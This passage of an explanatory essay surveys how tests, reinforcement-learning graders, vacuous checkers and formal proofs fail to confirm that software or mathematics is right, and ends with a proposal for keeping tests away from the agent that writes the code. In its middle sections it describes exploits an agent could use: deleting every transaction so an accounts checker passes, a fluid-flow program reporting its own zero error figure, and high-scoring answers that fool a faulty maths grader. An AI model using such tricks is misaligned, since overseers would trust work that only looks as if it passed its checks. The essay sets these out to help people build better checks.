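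The 906 are a minimum, because the researchers did not look for legal inputs to replace the illegal ones. They make up 4.4% of the accepted programs, while the strengthened SWE-bench suites rejected about a fifth of accepted patches. The rate may be lower because contest organisers write tests to catch other people's mistakes, whereas the developers behind SWE-bench's tests wrote them for a single fix.

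Codex's new tests were not better overall than AtCoder's official tests, which rejected 1,136 programs that Codex's tests accepted. Each suite found faults that the other missed, so running both is better than running either alone.

### Faults in the graders

A grader also has to read the response, compare it with something and record the result, and it can go wrong at any step. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests graders of the kind developers use in reinforcement learning. Its main results concern faults that Ray planted. For example, one mathematics grader treated the first number in a response as the final answer, even if the response went on to reach a different conclusion.

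The faulty graders accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong instructions to software tools and 56% of wrong programs. These figures show how much harm a simple mistake can do, not how often real graders contain one. Ray also ran a search that repeatedly kept and modified high-scoring answers. With the faulty mathematics grader, the final answers averaged 0.97 out of 1, but a stricter grader accepted only 15% of them.

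Ray then tried existing tools. The widely used math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value without stating it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a fault depends on what the task required. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool instructions, but it had failed to read any of them. Correct instructions would have revealed this problem, but the set contained none.

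Carefully built graders also have faults. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked agents to revive old scientific software and to write engineering programs from specifications. While building and auditing the hidden graders, they found 28 defects, of which 24 made graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

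They found many of the defects in two ways. One was to solve each task by the method its specification prescribed and compare the result with the grader's threshold. This revealed four thresholds that the prescribed method could not meet. The other was to look for models that independently gave the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, which differed from the reference because the reference used a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, because in another task four programs agreed with each other and the reference was right. The grading was at fault there because it measured the area of a self-crossing shape differently.

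Both methods start from correct or plausible work that the grader rejects. As with the SWE-bench audits, the 24 to 2 split is therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of fault is.

One of the two lenient graders checked a program that simulates fluid flow. Such programs normally divide space into a grid and solve equations across it. The researchers had a 134-line program that used no grid, copied the exact solutions printed in the specification, and reported an error measure of zero without calculating it. After they renamed one label in its output, it passed every check, because the grader used the program's own error figure instead of calculating one from its results.

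An earlier version of the research presented success on this task as evidence that the models could write real fluid solvers, but the researchers withdrew that claim. The three strongest models did write real solvers, though people could tell only by reading the code.

### Checks that pass because nothing is there

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a checker for an agent that repairs a company's accounts. The checker required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because both totals would then be zero and no transaction would lack a category.

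They call such a check *vacuous*, meaning that it passes if the thing it was written to check is absent. The agent's instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the checker did not enforce this. Both of the checker's requirements are reasonable, so a reviewer who reads it line by line may not notice that it lacks a requirement that the transactions still exist.

A checker can pass a document because its own search misses what it should check. One checker, meant to catch invented legal citations, took the names of known law reports from a reference file, searched the document for citations to those reports, and verified each one it found. When the document cited an invented case from a law report that was not in the file, as an invented citation may well do, the search found no citations and the document passed.

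The researchers found 47 vacuous checkers in their own published collection, all of which had passed review. The usual fix is to check first that the material exists. For the accounts, they listed the original transactions and required each one to remain, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. But requiring too much material can reject good work, so somebody has to decide how much there should be.

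An existence check doesn't help if the value used to judge a piece of work comes from the work itself, as the fluid program's error figure did. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat this as a separate fault, and the remedy is to calculate the value independently.

After the repairs, the checkers rejected all 209 mutants in which a tool had damaged the agent's finished work. But the researchers had used the same mutants to guide the repairs, and a mutation score loses its value when people improve a checker against the mutants used to score it. Otherwise, the result would put the rate of false acceptance below 1.8% at 95% confidence. When the researchers tested the repaired checkers, without further changes, on a new family of mutants, the checkers accepted 23.3% of them.

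### What a machine-checked proof covers

All of these methods run a program on a limited number of inputs, while a machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many. The programmer writes a precise formal statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and software checks every step of the proof.

For the leap-year function, the formal statement could be that, for every year, the function returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. Nobody can prove this of the original function, which fails for 1900, or of the version with a special exception for 1900, which fails for 2100. A proof for the corrected function covers every year, so it closes the evaluation gap, provided the proof-checking software is sound. But if the formal statement leaves out the century rule, the original faulty function has a valid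 proof.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in a study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each, several computers cooperate to store data or process requests. Such systems are notoriously hard to program.

| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
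| Unverified code linking the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in parts |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, a tool could approve incorrect programs |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | A specification did not require the server to ignore repeated requests |
| The verified protocols | 0 | – |

They searched for more than eight months, including for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate. They found no protocol mistakes, although mature systems without proofs have many, so the proofs had achieved a great deal. Most of the bugs they did find came from the environment gap, in this case false assumptions about the network, the disk or the available memory.

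The specification in the last example was IronFleet's. A network can deliver the same request twice, which could make a bank's server carry out the same payment twice. IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. The researchers changed seven lines to switch this protection off, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the protection part of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

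The altered server was in effect a surviving mutant. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a verified program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. Mutation testing can therefore find weak specifications as well as weak test suites.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

AI systems now write many proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. Some of the best-known examples concern problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the mathematician John Carlos Baez, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a trivial proof for Erdős problem 480 by exploiting a mistake in the problem's translation into Lean.

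Problem 124 is a better documented case with a subtler mismatch. In November 2025, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for it without human help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Its proof appeared to contribute nothing to the harder version in the original paper.

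The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key condition in the easier version, which made the problem follow from a known result (quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*). The Lean statement matched what Erdős had written in at least one place. Bloom thought that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, though he called this speculation. Checking the proof more carefully could not have shown which version Erdős meant.

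A question can also remain open because one word in it has more than one definition. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI system's work on part of problem 741, which concerns the "density" of a set of numbers. The system disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under another, but it remains open under a third.

Software can handle part of this problem, as Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark shows. Each task has a trusted Lean statement, and a checking program accepts a proof only if it proves the identical statement from the same definitions, without extra assumptions. This stops an AI system from substituting an easier problem. People still have to judge whether the trusted statement captures the original problem, so Bloom reviewed every statement that the team had translated automatically. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the risk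 of a mistranslation is relatively low for conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, because they usually involve only whole numbers and elementary operations.

A set of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems gives a rough idea of how much formal proof can contribute. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 (6.5% of the 200) were "meaningfully correct". Joseph Myers argues in a discussion with Justin Asher (Myers and Asher (2026)) that requiring Lean proofs would help to separate the 137 from the 63, but would do much less to show whether a solution had proved anything interesting. The other 50 technically correct solutions could therefore still pass, so *LeanMarathon* (2026) is only partly right to say that a complete Lean proof closes the gap between the 200 solutions and the 13.

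### Why the other two gaps stay open

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that the requirement gap or the environment gap is closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, somebody would have to show that, in every situation that matters, the written requirements allow exactly the behaviour that the people responsible would accept.

People cannot feasibly record their judgement of every situation in advance, because there are too many situations. A manager may also not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid the first four-figure one. A model trained to predict people's judgements would not solve the problem, because it could match every past judgement and still be wrong about the next case.

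Similarly, adding detail to a description of the environment makes it longer, but it may still leave something out. Testing in the real world avoids the description, but some conditions, such as a large power failure or a security breach, are too expensive or dangerous to try. The world also changes after the test.

Their exception is the adder for 8-bit numbers. Suppose it only has to output (x + y) mod 256 under the ordinary rules of logic, so that 200 + 100 gives 300 − 256 = 44. That requirement covers everything anyone wants from the adder, and the assumed environment includes every possible pair of inputs, so neither gap remains.

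Part of this argument follows from the definitions. If intent has no authoritative written form, no procedure can certify that the requirements match it. We also can't tell from the argument how large the gaps are in any particular project. A function that sorts numbers is much closer to the adder than a system that handles refunds is, so a proof may leave little to worry about for the sorting function and a great deal for the refund system.

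### Keeping the tests from the builder

In October 2026, Sion and April proposed a procedure that separates the agent that builds a program from the one that tests it. Before any code exists, a person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists what somebody must demonstrate before release. For a document service, one entry might be that no user can obtain another user's document by opening, listing, searching or exporting. The contract also states the evidence required, such as tests that kill every mutant of the code that checks permissions.

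The testing agent then works in two phases. In the first, it writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface without seeing the code, and these tests can't change afterwards. In the second, it reads the code and adds tests for weaknesses it finds, including surviving mutants. If a test fails, the builder learns what input caused the failure, what happened and which guarantee the program broke, but never sees the test.

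Sion and April tried the two testing phases on three small services, using 46 faults planted in correct versions of them. On average, the builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults and the two-phase tests detected 95.4%. The testing agent used the same model as the builder but started with a fresh context. An agent using another company's model detected only 85.1%, but because only one pair of models was compared, this could reflect that model's ability rather than its independence from the builder's.

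The builder's finished programs were all correct, so the study could not show whether the procedure stops faulty programs from being released. But a rule that every test must pass blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. Most of the failures came from a fault in the researchers' own software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. The builder noticed the pattern and refused to change its code.

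With that fault corrected, the rule still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, although only 0.7% of the two-phase tests were wrong. A few wrong tests are enough to cause this. If each test in a 100-test suite independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of such suites will contain at least one wrong test. Sion and April therefore want people to see which tests the builder disputes and why, not just a verdict.

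People also have to decide whether the contract describes what they want, answer questions that the specification leaves open, and accept or refuse the remaining risks. The testing agent can help by pointing out ambiguities, and in its first phase it raised at least one question in 91% of runs. But no agent asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is the question Sion and April use in their example contract. The study produced no contracts or final reports, so the human part of the proposal remains untested.

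Monitoring has to check the assumptions about the world that the tests rely on. In the proposal, an incident that contradicts an assumption leads to a new guarantee or open question in the contract. Krentsel and colleagues add that a new version should go to a few users first, with a tested way to withdraw it. For the data store that kept seeds instead of values, they suggest a monitor that compares each returned value with the one the customer stored. But if an agent writes the monitors from the same incomplete requirements, the monitors may have the same omissions, so operators need to review them and add measurements from an independent source.
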